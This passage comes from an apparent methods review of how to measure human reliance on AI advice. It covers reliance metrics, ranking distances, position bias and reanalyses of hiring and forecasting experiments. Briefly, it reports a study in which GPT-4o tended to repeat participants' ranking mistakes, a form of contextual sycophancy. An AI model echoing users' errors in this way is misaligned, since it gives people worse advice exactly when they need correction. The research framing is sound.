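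In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is plainly sensible, but under the definition it counts as a mistake on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when a person would expect it to outperform them.

They also argue that people can score well on outcome-graded reliance and still get poor results. Suppose Avery can classify images correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show them both exactly when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on themselves. Avery ends up right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time and Blake 55%, though both have relied on the AI almost perfectly. This objection seems weaker to me than the one about luck,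 because a measure of how people use advice isn't supposed to measure how good they are at the job, but it is a reason to report accuracy as well.

The objection about luck is stronger when nobody can know the outcome for certain, such as whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. But following the advice is a real lapse when a researcher has planted an error that participants can find, such as a recommendation to interview an accountant with no accounting qualification. Luck also matters less when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, since unforeseeable errors lower the scores of both. A difference in RSR between two groups can therefore be informative even when an RSR of 0.6 doesn't mean that people were careless 40% of the time.

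Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow whichever is better on average, the human or the AI, and that a perfect score on both measures is probably only a theoretical goal.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to calculate strategy-graded reliance. They start from a conflict in earlier research. When a human with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the human seems to have followed the AI too little. But when researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the human followed it too much.

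Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The reliance level, γ, is the switch rate, or the probability that someone takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The recruiter's γ is 0.70. Guo and colleagues then compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often the human and the AI are right in each kind of case and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be one point per correct decision, or the researcher can penalize some mistakes more than others.

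Suppose the recruiter's 40 disagreements with the AI concern 20 applicants for technical jobs and 20 for sales jobs. The AI is right about 17 of the technical applicants and 7 of the sales applicants, and the recruiter is right about the rest. The 60 cases of initial agreement add the same amount to each of the four quantities the framework needs, so the table omits them.

| Quantity | What it means here | Correct decisions out of 40 |
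|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever party is better overall, here the AI | 24 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the AI on technical jobs and the recruiter's own answer on sales jobs | 30 |
| Best possible at the recruiter's reliance level | Follow the AI on all 20 technical applicants and eight sales applicants | 27.6 |
| Actual performance | What the recruiter did | 24 |

The third figure is 17 + 8 × 0.35 + 12 × 0.65, because the AI judges 35% of these sales applicants correctly and the recruiter judges 65% correctly.

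The benchmark exceeds the baseline by six decisions, which is the most that combining the two parties' judgements could add. Guo and colleagues express the losses as shares of this amount:

- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Here it is (30 − 27.6)/6 = 40%.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Here it is (27.6 − 24)/6 = 60%.

The rational decision-maker follows the AI in half of the disagreements, while the recruiter follows it in 70% and so over-relies on it. Following the AI less often would recover at most 40% of the possible gain. To recover the rest, the recruiter would have to recognise that the AI is better at technical jobs.

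Measuring losses in payoffs also gives small mistakes less weight than large ones. If the AI and the recruiter are equally likely to be right about an applicant, it makes no difference on average whether the recruiter follows the AI. RAIR and RSR would count a wrong choice in that case as heavily as one where the AI was obviously better.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and five of the conditions showed them the AI's predictions. The original study ranked these conditions by accuracy and by how often people accepted the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues found that people in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. Even the rational decision-maker gained very little from having the human's answers in addition to the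 AI's. This may be because people are not very good at the task. In Schemmer and colleagues' version, people working alone were right only about 55% of the time. An experiment like this can test whether people defer to a more accurate AI, but it is poorly suited to testing whether people and the AI work well together.

The reanalysis also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss. This is a little surprising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and so doesn't show which predictions to doubt. Both losses are divided by the possible gain, which was tiny in this experiment, so modest differences can look large.

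The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test, with four possible answers each. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the two together did better than either alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal in all four explanation conditions, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which came from difficulty telling which answers were wrong, so teaching people to trust the AI less would barely have helped.

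In the third study, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people in 2021 to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, the group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely. Participants also did better when they gave a probability of re-arrest than when they answered yes or no.

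### What could people have known?

The framework's weak point is that it requires an assumption about what the rational decision-maker knows. The recruiter's results look quite different under three such assumptions.

| What the rational decision-maker can tell | Best result out of 40 | Ideal reliance level | Verdict on the recruiter, at 0.70 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
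| Only that the AI is better overall | 24 | 1.00 | Under-relies | Undefined | Undefined |
| Which job each applicant wants | 30 | 0.50 | Over-relies | 40% | 60% |
| Who is right in every case | 40 | 0.60 | Over-relies | 25% | 75% |

The same decisions count as under-reliance in the first row and over-reliance in the other two. The losses in the first row are undefined because no gain over the baseline is possible. That row assumes the recruiter could not tell the cases apart at all, which is probably wrong, because the recruiter was right 24 times and someone guessing which 28 times to follow the AI would expect to be right only 21.6 times. The last row's assumption is too strong, because no one could know the answer in every case.

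Guo and colleagues' main analysis can exaggerate discrimination loss because it treats the observed data as the full truth. If a case appears only once, the rational decision-maker in effect knows how it turned out, which raises the benchmark. As a check, they grouped similar cases so that the rational decision-maker could no longer tell them apart, and reached the same conclusions. This makes the finding about the law school questions more convincing, though a different grouping could still change the size of the losses.

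Even the middle row may be unfair to participants, because the rational decision-maker knows how accurate the AI is in the experiment and participants may not. Schemmer and colleagues gave people no accuracy figure, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* gave them a misleading one. Following the AI could therefore count as over-reliance under the framework even when it was reasonable given what participants had been told.

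Fok and Weld list several things a person might reasonably base a decision on, including the AI's past record, the details of the case and the recommendation itself. For example, if a recruiter knows that the AI seldom recommends unsuitable applicants but often rejects good ones, it makes sense to accept its positive recommendations and check only the rejections. A researcher could build a benchmark from exactly the information that participants received and preregister it.

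Like RAIR and RSR, the framework also requires knowing what each person would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating this from a model of how people decide without AI, which would avoid asking for a first decision that may change behaviour. Such a model could work for group averages, but it would often be wrong about individuals. Guo and colleagues' method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who settles on an estimate halfway between the two.

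For a hiring experiment with planted errors, RAIR and RSR are probably the better main measures, because participants can find the errors and the calculation needs no model of what they knew. Researchers should publish the counts used to calculate them, along with the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. For predictions of repayment or re-arrest, which even the best forecaster will often get wrong, a rational benchmark is a fairer measure.

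### What questionnaires add

In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments also asked people how they felt about the AI or their decisions. The most common question, used in eight experiments, was how confident people were in their decisions. Five experiments used a standard scale of trust in automation, and four used another rating of trust.

Questionnaire answers about reliance predict behaviour only loosely. In the fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A researcher who used the questionnaire in place of behaviour would misjudge how much many participants relied on the AI.

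Even if trust ratings matched reliance more closely, they wouldn't show whether that reliance was appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more good advice (a higher RAIR) but also more bad advice (a lower RSR). A high trust score could therefore come from someone the AI helps or someone it misleads. RAIR was also 9 points higher with highlighted words than without them, but average trust was almost the same (4.40 and 4.45).

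Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. In the fact-checking experiment, people who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who consulted the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI. Two people may follow the same recommendation, one after checking the evidence and the other after reading only the AI's explanation, and their final decisions alone wouldn't show the difference.

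Confidence ratings can show that the AI influenced a person whose yes/no answer stayed the same. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant with a confidence of 6 out of 7, learns that the AI disagrees, and rejects the applicant again with a confidence of 3. RAIR or RSR would record only that the recruiter kept the first answer. Ratings are also useful in cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, which RAIR and RSR leave out. If the recruiter's confidence rises sharply after the AI agrees with a wrong decision, the recruiter may be less likely to look at the CV again.

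It may be more useful to ask people for beliefs that the researcher can check. Guo and colleagues point out that people can follow the AI in the wrong cases because they misjudge its accuracy or their own. A researcher could ask participants how many of the 40 disagreements they think the AI got right, and how many they got right themselves. A recruiter who answers 35 and 5 when the correct numbers are 24 and 16 overestimates the AI and underestimates their own judgment, which is a different problem from knowing the totals but not which 24 cases the AI got right.

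## Measuring how far an algorithm moves a person's ranking

RAIR and RSR treat the first answer, the advice and the final answer as either right or wrong, but a ranking can be partly right. For example, the six candidates have grades from 6 for A down to 1 for F, and the algorithm's flawed ranking, A D C B E F, swaps B and D. A participant might first rank the candidates B A C D E F, then change the order to A D B C E F after seeing the algorithm's ranking.

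None of these three rankings is entirely correct. By an all-or-nothing standard, the participant started with a wrong answer, received wrong advice and gave a wrong final answer. RAIR and RSR leave out such cases. The final ranking also differs from the algorithm's, so the participant wouldn't count as having switched. Yet D, whom the algorithm overrates, has risen from fourth place to second in the participant's ranking.

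Exact matches will always be rare, since six candidates can be ordered in 720 ways. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, object that exact matching treats a new person at the top the same as a swap between two nearly tied people near the bottom.

### Counting reversed pairs and shifted places

Kendall distance is the number of pairs that appear in opposite order in two rankings. The participant's first ranking differs from the algorithm's on four of the 15 pairs: A and B, B and C, B and D, and C and D. The participant's final ranking differs from the algorithm's only on B and C.

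Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each candidate shifts between two rankings. Between the participant's first ranking and the algorithm's, A shifts by one place, B by three and D by two, for a total of 6. Between the participant's final ranking and the algorithm's, only B and C shift, by one place each, for a total of 2.

| Rankings compared | Kendall distance | Footrule |
|---|---|---|
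| Participant's first ranking and the algorithm's | 4 | 6 |
| Participant's final ranking and the algorithm's | 1 | 2 |
| Participant's first ranking and the grades | 1 | 2 |
| Participant's final ranking and the grades | 2 | 4 |
| Algorithm's ranking and the grades | 3 | 4 |

The participant moved towards the algorithm's ranking. By Kendall distance, their final ranking is further from the correct order than their initial ranking was, but closer to it than the algorithm's.

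Dividing the movement by the starting distance gives the share of the gap that the participant closed, much like the weight of advice for numerical estimates. Here the share is 3/4 by Kendall distance and 4/6 by the footrule. It is undefined for someone whose initial ranking matches the algorithm's, because the starting distance is zero.

Obviously weak candidates make any two rankings look more alike. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a tau of 0.89 between human and AI evaluations of 75 search systems, which fell to 0.84 when the researchers removed the 15 lowest-ranked systems. The effect is much larger in a short list. Tau between the participant's first ranking and the algorithm's is 0.47, but it drops to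 −0.33 without E and F, whom everyone puts last. Adding obviously weak candidates to a list can therefore make a participant seem to agree with the algorithm even when they disagree on most of the other pairs.

### Errors near the top

Kendall distance and the footrule count a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, but an employer who interviews only the top two people doesn't care who comes fifth. A more practical measure is the total grade of the people on the shortlist.

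| Shortlist size | First shortlist (total grade) | Final shortlist (total grade) | Names shared with the algorithm's shortlist, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (5) | A (6) | 0, then 1 |
| 2 | B, A (11) | A, D (9) | 1, then 2 |
| 3 | B, A, C (15) | A, D, B (14) | 2, then 2 |
| 4 | B, A, C, D (18) | A, D, B, C (18) | 4, then 4 |

An employer with two interview slots loses two grade points because D displaces B. An employer who wants only one person is better off, because the algorithm was right about A. With three slots, D replaces C, but the participant's shortlist still shares as many names with the algorithm's as before. Because the result depends on shortlist size, the researcher should fix that size before collecting data, preferably at the number of people the job would require in practice.

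Researchers usually measure the overlap between long shortlists with Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. *Humble AI in the real-world* used it to compare a hiring platform's original rankings with versions reordered to account for uncertainty, assuming that recruiters see 50 of 1,000 candidates. Across 16 vacancies, similarity ranged from 0 (no shared names) to 0.695 (41 of 50 names shared).

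The researchers also calculated rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every length and gives more weight to the top. The two lists for an office administrator shared about 24 names and those for a ReactJS developer about 12, but rank-biased overlap was lower for the administrator (0.163 against 0.224) because the administrator lists differed more near the top.

Researchers can similarly weight Kendall distance so that changes near the top count more. In one version that Chen and Jagadish use, the step between first and second place has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one above it. A candidate who moves gets the average weight of the steps crossed, and each reversed pair adds the product of its two candidates' weights to the distance. In a list of four, swapping the first two candidates adds 1/4, and swapping the last two adds 1/64.

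By this measure, the participant's ranking improved. Its weighted distance from the grades fell from 0.25 to 0.07, because putting A back in first place outweighs the two new mistakes lower down. The unweighted Kendall distance doubled over the same revision.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is another top-weighted measure. A common version divides each candidate's grade by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is the candidate's place, so second place counts for 63% as much as first and third place for 50%. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for the correct order, giving a score of up to 1. The participant's score barely changes over all six places, rising from 0.973 to 0.976, but it falls from 0.96 to 0.86 when only the top two are counted.

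These measures contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about which mistakes matter most. Chen and Jagadish suggest starting from the decisions that depend on the ranking. If a university admits the top ten applicants and gives scholarships to the top three, swapping first and second place changes neither decision. Swapping third and fourth changes who gets a scholarship, and swapping tenth and eleventh changes who gets in. The researcher can give each of these changes its own penalty, with a larger penalty for swaps near a cut-off than for swaps in the middle of a group whose members are all treated the same.

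### Applying RAIR and RSR to pairs

Each pair of candidates has a right order and a wrong one, so a researcher could apply RAIR and RSR to the four pairs on which the participant and the algorithm initially disagreed.

| Pair | Better candidate | Participant first preferred | Algorithm preferred | Participant finally preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
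| B and D | B | B | D | D |
| C and D | C | C | D | D |

On one pair, the participant's first answer was wrong and the algorithm's was right. The participant switched to the algorithm's answer, so RAIR is 1 of 1. On the other three pairs, the participant's first answer was right and the algorithm's was wrong. The participant kept only one of those three answers, so RSR is 1 of 3.

This pairwise calculation is an illustration, not an established method. Its main weakness is that the pairs within a list aren't independent. Once the participant had put D above B and kept B above C, D had to be above C, so the last row of the table doesn't record a separate decision. In a list of ten, moving one person from last place to first reverses nine pairs, and counting these as nine decisions would greatly overstate the evidence. It is safer to treat each participant as one unit when estimating how uncertain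 the results are.

The denominators are also small, and can be zero. A participant who starts with the correct order has no RAIR, because the algorithm has nothing to correct. Casolin and colleagues had the same problem with participants who initially agreed with the AI on every trial, and set both measures to 50% for them. Such cases could be common in a ranking experiment, and setting them to 50% would pull the group's average towards that value. Summing the counts across participants before dividing avoids this, but gives more weight to people who disagreed with the algorithm more often.

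A researcher could instead judge the list as a whole. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) classifies reliance by whether following the advice would have improved the participant's performance, which also works for partly correct answers. By that standard, this participant should have ignored the algorithm, because adopting its whole ranking would have left three reversed pairs instead of one. But taking only its advice about A and B would have produced a perfect ranking. The whole-list measure doesn't credit this kind of selective use, as the pairwise measure does.

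### Ranking stocks with no correct order

The distances to the algorithm's ranking don't depend on the grades, so researchers can measure movement even when no correct order exists. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 Americans with stock market experience rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss their rankings with an AI, and then rank the companies again. Participants saw data from real companies with the names removed, along with one argument for investing in each company and one against. The researchers chose companies that were about equally good prospects, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

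The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. They rotated through the six orders, using each equally often. In a 2 × 2 design, they also varied whether the AI matched its style to the participant's personality and whether it tied its arguments to facts such as the participant's job, income and values.

After the conversation, 47.1% of participants changed their ranking. The share was 59.2% when the AI used arguments tied to the participant's life and 35.0% when it didn't. Those arguments also increased the average movement towards the AI's ranking from 0.98 to 1.48 on the footrule, which can only be 0, 2 or 4 for three companies. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no clear effect.

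This movement shows that the algorithm influenced a participant, but not that the participant made a mistake. Either order was defensible, so moving Company A from second place to first wasn't an error, and keeping it second wasn't a sign of good judgement. Researchers can create a correct order for a similar task by fixing the investor's priorities. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants ranked assets for an investor with a set profile, and the researchers compared the result with an expert's ranking for that profile.

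Rahman and colleagues' experiment had no group that ranked the companies twice without advice, because every participant talked to an AI. Even among those who got neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% changed their ranking, and some of them might have done so without the AI, after looking at the companies again.

The average movement towards the AI is easier to interpret because of the rotation. On the footrule, any order of three companies is an average of 2.67 away from the six possible orders, and participants started an average of 2.65 away from the AI's ranking. Without the AI's influence, this average would have stayed about the same, however often people changed their minds. It fell by about 1.2, which is good evidence that the AI influenced participants. Only one participant ended up further from the AI's ranking than they started, so aimless reshuffling seems to have been rare.

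The evidence for personalised arguments depends on the measure. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. These ratings shifted towards the AI's ranking by almost the same amount with personalised arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4). The results may differ between measures because a small change of opinion about two closely rated companies can reverse their order. No one invested any money, so it isn't clear which measure would better predict how people invest their savings.

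Participants who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it but considered its advice less correct. They moved further partly because they had more room to move closer. Participants closed a similar share of the gap whether they started at a distance of 2 (50%) or 4 (45%).

Assigning the AI's ranking in advance also meant that only the participant's ranking could change. A chatbot that forms its own view may adapt to the user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed them with GPT-4o and ranked them again. The researchers used NDCG to score the top six places against an expert ranking that the AI didn't have. People with worse first rankings got worse advice, and the AI tended to repeat their mistakes. Harder scenarios might explain part of this link,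 since they could make both the first rankings and the advice worse. But if a chatbot does copy a participant's ranking, the distance between the two rankings shrinks even when the participant's hasn't changed.

### Movement without advice

People may revise a ranking even without advice. Their answers contain random error, particularly when they have no firm view about two similar candidates, so a second ranking can be closer to the algorithm's by chance.

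Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe how random error in ratings misled psychologists for decades. In a typical experiment, people rated items such as music albums, chose between two they had rated equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item tended to rise and the rejected one to fall, and researchers concluded that choosing had changed people's preferences. Izuma and Murayama got the same pattern when they simulated people whose preferences never changed but whose ratings contained random error. Part of the apparent change arose because the choice revealed which item people already preferred. Experiments that corrected for this found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. The same problem affects experiments that use rankings instead of ratings.

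Random error in a person's first answers can distort RAIR and RSR, because both measures select cases by comparing those answers with the algorithm's. Suppose a participant puts any two candidates in the right order 80% of the time, and judges them afresh on each occasion. If the participant never saw the algorithm's ranking, their second answer would still be right 80% of the time, whether or not their first answer was. The researcher would calculate 0.8 for both RAIR and RSR. The sum of 1.6 would suggest that the participant was excellent at telling good advice from bad, even though they had received none. People remember their first answers and tend to repeat them, so the distortion would usually be smaller.

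As with single choices, the researcher can measure the size of the distortion by having a control group revise its rankings without advice and calculating how much closer those rankings move to the algorithm's.

In a single-stage experiment, researchers compare only the final rankings of randomly assigned groups. Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023), in *Help or Hinder?*, asked 200 people to combine three rankings of students into one for awarding scholarships. Half had a tool that displayed fairness measures and could generate a ranking balanced across racial groups. Their final rankings were more balanced than the other half's (average imbalance of 0.15 against 0.31, where 0 is perfect balance) and represented the three original rankings about as well. The comparison can't separate the effect of the generated ranking from that of the fairness displays.

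Izuma and Murayama point out that even with random assignment, a treatment may change how much random error people's answers contain. An explanation of the algorithm's ranking, for example, might lead participants to read the CVs more carefully the second time. Their rankings would then move closer to a sound ranking even if they ignored the algorithm's ranking.

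## Telling reliance on the algorithm from reading the top of the list

Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose items near the top of a list, whoever or whatever ordered it. An algorithm's ranking normally puts the candidates it scores highest at the top, so position bias is easy to mistake for reliance on the algorithm. A control group that never sees the algorithm's ranking still sees the candidates in some order, and that order can also affect whom people choose.

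A recruiter might invite the top-ranked candidate because that candidate is the best, because the recruiter is deferring to the algorithm, or because the recruiter started at the top and stopped at the first person who seemed good enough. An employer who wants better decisions needs to know which reason applies. Warning recruiters about the algorithm's errors might help if they are deferring to it, but it would do little for recruiters who would also take the first few names from an alphabetical list.

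### Stopping at the first good candidate

*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on the researchers' work with a large European company, where human resources staff chose how to sort the candidates, for example by last name. Some staff searched the whole list and others only part of it. The staff aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate and cared more about finding people who met the minimum requirements than about ranking them.

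Alvarez and colleagues turned these habits into two models. In the "best-*k*" model, the recruiter evaluates everyone and picks the *k* candidates with the highest scores. In the "good-*k*" model, the recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding *k* candidates who score above a minimum. If the recruiter scores candidates consistently, the order of the list can affect only the good-*k* choices.

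Suppose three recruiters each invite two of the six graded candidates, using the flawed ranking A D C B E F. The recruiter who stops early accepts anyone except E and F, the two weakest.

| Recruiter | Invites from the sound ranking | Invites from the flawed ranking | Invites from the flawed ranking, shown upside down with the algorithm's ranks beside the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everyone | A, B | A, B | A, B |
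| Defers to the algorithm | A, B | A, D | A, D |
| Stops early | A, B | A, D | B, C |

The sound ranking doesn't distinguish the recruiters. The flawed ranking distinguishes only the one who judges every candidate, because the other two make the same mistake for different reasons. Only the upside-down list distinguishes all three.

Alvarez and colleagues tested their models in simulations but also cite experiments with real evaluators. In one, a grading platform listed students alphabetically by default, and equally good work got different marks depending on the student's last name. Nobody treats alphabetical order as advice, so deference can't explain the difference. In another, admissions officers judged the same applicant more favourably after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. Order can therefore affect choices even when people read the whole list.

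### Changing the order and the label

Better candidates tend to appear higher in a list, so the most direct way to separate the effect of quality from that of position is to shuffle it. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a company that randomly swapped the positions of some professionals in its search results. Customers still contacted those near the top much more often, but the position bias was much smaller than the company had estimated from unshuffled results. Part of what had looked like position bias was probably customers choosing better professionals.

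Shuffling doesn't separate position bias from deference, though, if people believe an algorithm produced the shuffled order. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, some participants saw candidates in random order, while others saw them in the order used by the freelancing site TaskRabbit or in one adjusted for gender balance. All ten candidates fitted on one page. After controlling for the candidates' visible features, the researchers found that someone about three places lower had roughly half the odds of being a participant's first choice, but only about a fifth lower odds of being among the four chosen.

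The researchers told everyone that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using full CVs, which participants couldn't see. Someone who picked the first name on a randomly ordered list may therefore have sensibly deferred to an algorithm with more information, or may just have read from the top, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Reversing the list is a stronger test than shuffling, because it puts the worst options first. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google's search results. One group saw the results in their original order, one saw the first two swapped, and one saw the whole page reversed, according to *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Pan and colleagues attribute this to trust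 in Google, but all three groups were using Google, so comparing the orders can't establish how much of the effect came from trust. Eye-tracking helps a little, because a student who looked at a better link further down and still chose the top one can't have simply stopped early.

A researcher can isolate deference by keeping the order the same and changing what participants believe about it. In a hypothetical experiment on the flawed ranking, three groups each shortlist two people. The figures below are invented.

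| What participants see | Share who shortlist D |
|---|---|
| Shuffled list, described as being in no particular order | 20% |
| Flawed ranking, described as being in no particular order | 32% |
| Flawed ranking, described as the algorithm's ranking | 40% |

D's position adds 12 percentage points, and the belief that an algorithm put D there adds another 8. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would attribute all 20 points to the algorithm. That total is a fair measure of the tool's effect in an office that bought it, but it overstates how much recruiters defer to the algorithm.

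The second group reads an untrue description, which some ethics boards may not allow. Saying nothing about the order is more honest, but participants may then guess that somebody sorted the list. With the upside-down list and printed ranks, everything participants read is true, although they may find the list odd.

### Ten jobs and sixteen versions of the task

Fabris and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on how a candidate's position in a list affects hiring decisions. They recruited 142 people in European countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person shortlisted candidates for ten jobs, plus an eleventh that served as an attention check. The researchers varied four features of the task: the length of the list (10 or 20 candidates), the length of the shortlist (one or three), whether profiles were fully visible or partly hidden behind a button,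 and whether the instructions mentioned an AI. Each participant did the whole task in one of the 16 resulting versions.

The order of candidates changed from job to job. The fitness-based ordering ranked them by their average ratings from independent judges. For the other two orderings, the researchers split the candidates into Europeans and non-Europeans, ranked each group by fitness and merged the two lists from the top. The discriminatory ordering took the next candidate from the European list with a probability of 80%, and the positive-action ordering did so with a probability of 20%. The ten jobs, 16 versions and three orderings made 480 combinations, and only two to four people made choices in each.

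This experiment measures position bias in two ways. The first is the mean normalised rank, which is the average position of the chosen candidates on a scale from 0 (top of the list) to 1 (bottom). The second is the share of choices from the bottom half. If people chose at random, these would be 0.5 and 50%.

| Feature | Mean normalised rank | Share chosen from the bottom half | p-value for the share |
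|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates similar / varied in quality | 0.34 / 0.25 | 31% / 18% | < 0.0001 |
| Details visible / hidden | 0.31 / 0.29 | 27% / 22% | 0.0007 |
| 10 / 20 candidates | 0.32 / 0.28 | 26% / 23% | 0.06 |
| Shortlist of three / one | 0.31 / 0.28 | 26% / 23% | 0.07 |
| AI not mentioned / mentioned | 0.30 / 0.29 | 25% / 24% | 0.4 |

The largest difference, between similar and varied candidates, is also the hardest to interpret. All three orderings put stronger candidates above weaker ones within each group, and no participant saw a random order. When candidates vary in quality, someone who reads every profile carefully will therefore choose mostly from the top half. The 18% could reflect good judgement, position bias or both.

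The 31% for similar candidates is better evidence of position bias. Order should hardly have mattered among them, yet the share was 19 points below an even split. Small differences in the judges' ratings may explain some of that gap.

The effect of shortlist length may be partly arithmetic. Someone who always takes the top name from a list of ten has a mean normalised rank of 0, while someone who always takes the top three has a mean of 0.11, because second and third place count as lower. Neither has looked further down the list than they had to. The observed difference between the two shortlist lengths was only 0.03.

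Hiding details had a clearer effect. With details hidden, participants saw only each candidate's name, latest job and latest degree, and had to click for the rest. They chose from the bottom half of the list more often when they saw full profiles, although Fabris and colleagues had expected the extra scrolling to strengthen position bias. A single extra click per candidate seems to have put some people off looking further, which fits stopping early better than it fits trusting the algorithm.

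### Why the AI label made no detectable difference

Mentioning an AI lowered the share of choices from the bottom half only slightly, from 25% to 24%. This is weak evidence that people were reading from the top rather than deferring to an algorithm, because participants were told that an AI had selected the ten candidates from 100 applicants, but not that it had ranked them. Someone who trusted the AI completely could conclude that all ten were good and that their order meant nothing.

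The other group may also have assumed that the list was ranked. Fabris and colleagues interviewed 12 people with recruitment experience as they did a version of the task that didn't mention AI. Most assumed that the order reflected years of experience or the number of matching skills. If the online participants assumed the same, both groups thought they were seeing a meaningful ranking.

The experiment could also easily have missed a label effect as small as two points. It detected the five-point effect of hidden details, but three-point differences for list length and shortlist length were not quite significant on the same measure.

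The interviews provide some evidence of early stopping. Most of the recruiters worked from the top down, and two also worked from the bottom up. Some compared later candidates against the first strong one. One said that under time pressure, "the first person you see that fits the requirements" would do, which is almost exactly the good-*k* model. Four said that neither the order nor demographic information would affect their choice, but people are often unaware of what influences them. The recruiters had also been through a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they may have been more careful than most.

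### How the order affected Europeans and non-Europeans

Position bias can turn a biased ordering into biased choices. Fabris and colleagues measured this with relative demographic disparity, which compares the two groups' chances of making the shortlist:

(European rate − non-European rate) / the higher of the two rates

If participants shortlist 20% of Europeans and 15% of non-Europeans, the disparity is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means equal chances, and a negative value means non-Europeans do better.

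The disparity was 0.22 under the discriminatory ordering, 0.12 under the fitness-based ordering and 0.01 under the positive-action ordering. The same candidates' chances changed when they moved up or down the list. But putting non-Europeans first only made the groups roughly equal, while putting Europeans first gave them a considerable advantage.

Fabris and colleagues treat this as an asymmetry in how people respond to rankings. But people may have responded symmetrically from an unequal starting point. Compared with the fitness-based ordering, the discriminatory ordering raised the disparity by 0.10 and the positive-action ordering lowered it by 0.11. That would leave unexplained why Europeans were already ahead under the fitness-based ordering, which gave the two groups nearly equal visibility.

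The disparity seems to come mostly from recent migrants, who made up half of the non-Europeans and had a 12% chance of making a shortlist. The other half were long-term residents whose profiles differed from European ones only in their names, and their chance was 18%, about the same as the Europeans' 17%. The average for all non-Europeans is therefore about 15%, which gives a disparity of (17 − 15)/17, or 0.12. The recent migrants' lower rate is enough to account for all of it.

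Recent migrants' profiles listed foreign employers and universities, and they used the unusual job terms that had probably lowered the judges' ratings (3.04 out of 5, against 3.28 for long-term residents). The lower ratings moved recent migrants down the list. Their 12% may reflect their employers, their wording, their position or all three. A researcher could isolate the effect of employers by showing the same profile at the same position with only the employers changed.

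### A split based on the results

Fabris and colleagues also compared high and low position bias. When position bias was high, the disparity was 0.41 under the discriminatory ordering, 0.19 under the fitness-based ordering and 0.02 under the positive-action ordering. When it was low, the discriminatory and positive-action orderings produced almost the same disparity (0.04 and 0.00). The researchers conclude that outcomes are more balanced when position influences people less.

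This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't assign position bias at random. They calculated it from participants' choices and then measured the disparity in those same choices. If people in one set of tasks happened to choose from the top, their shortlists were bound to resemble the top of the list, which under the discriminatory ordering was mostly European. With 160 combinations of job and task version and about nine completed lists for each, chance alone would have put some combinations in the "high" group. A fairer test would compare the disparity across conditions the researchers did assign, such as visible and hidden details, or use half of the participants to classify the tasks and the other half to measure the disparity.

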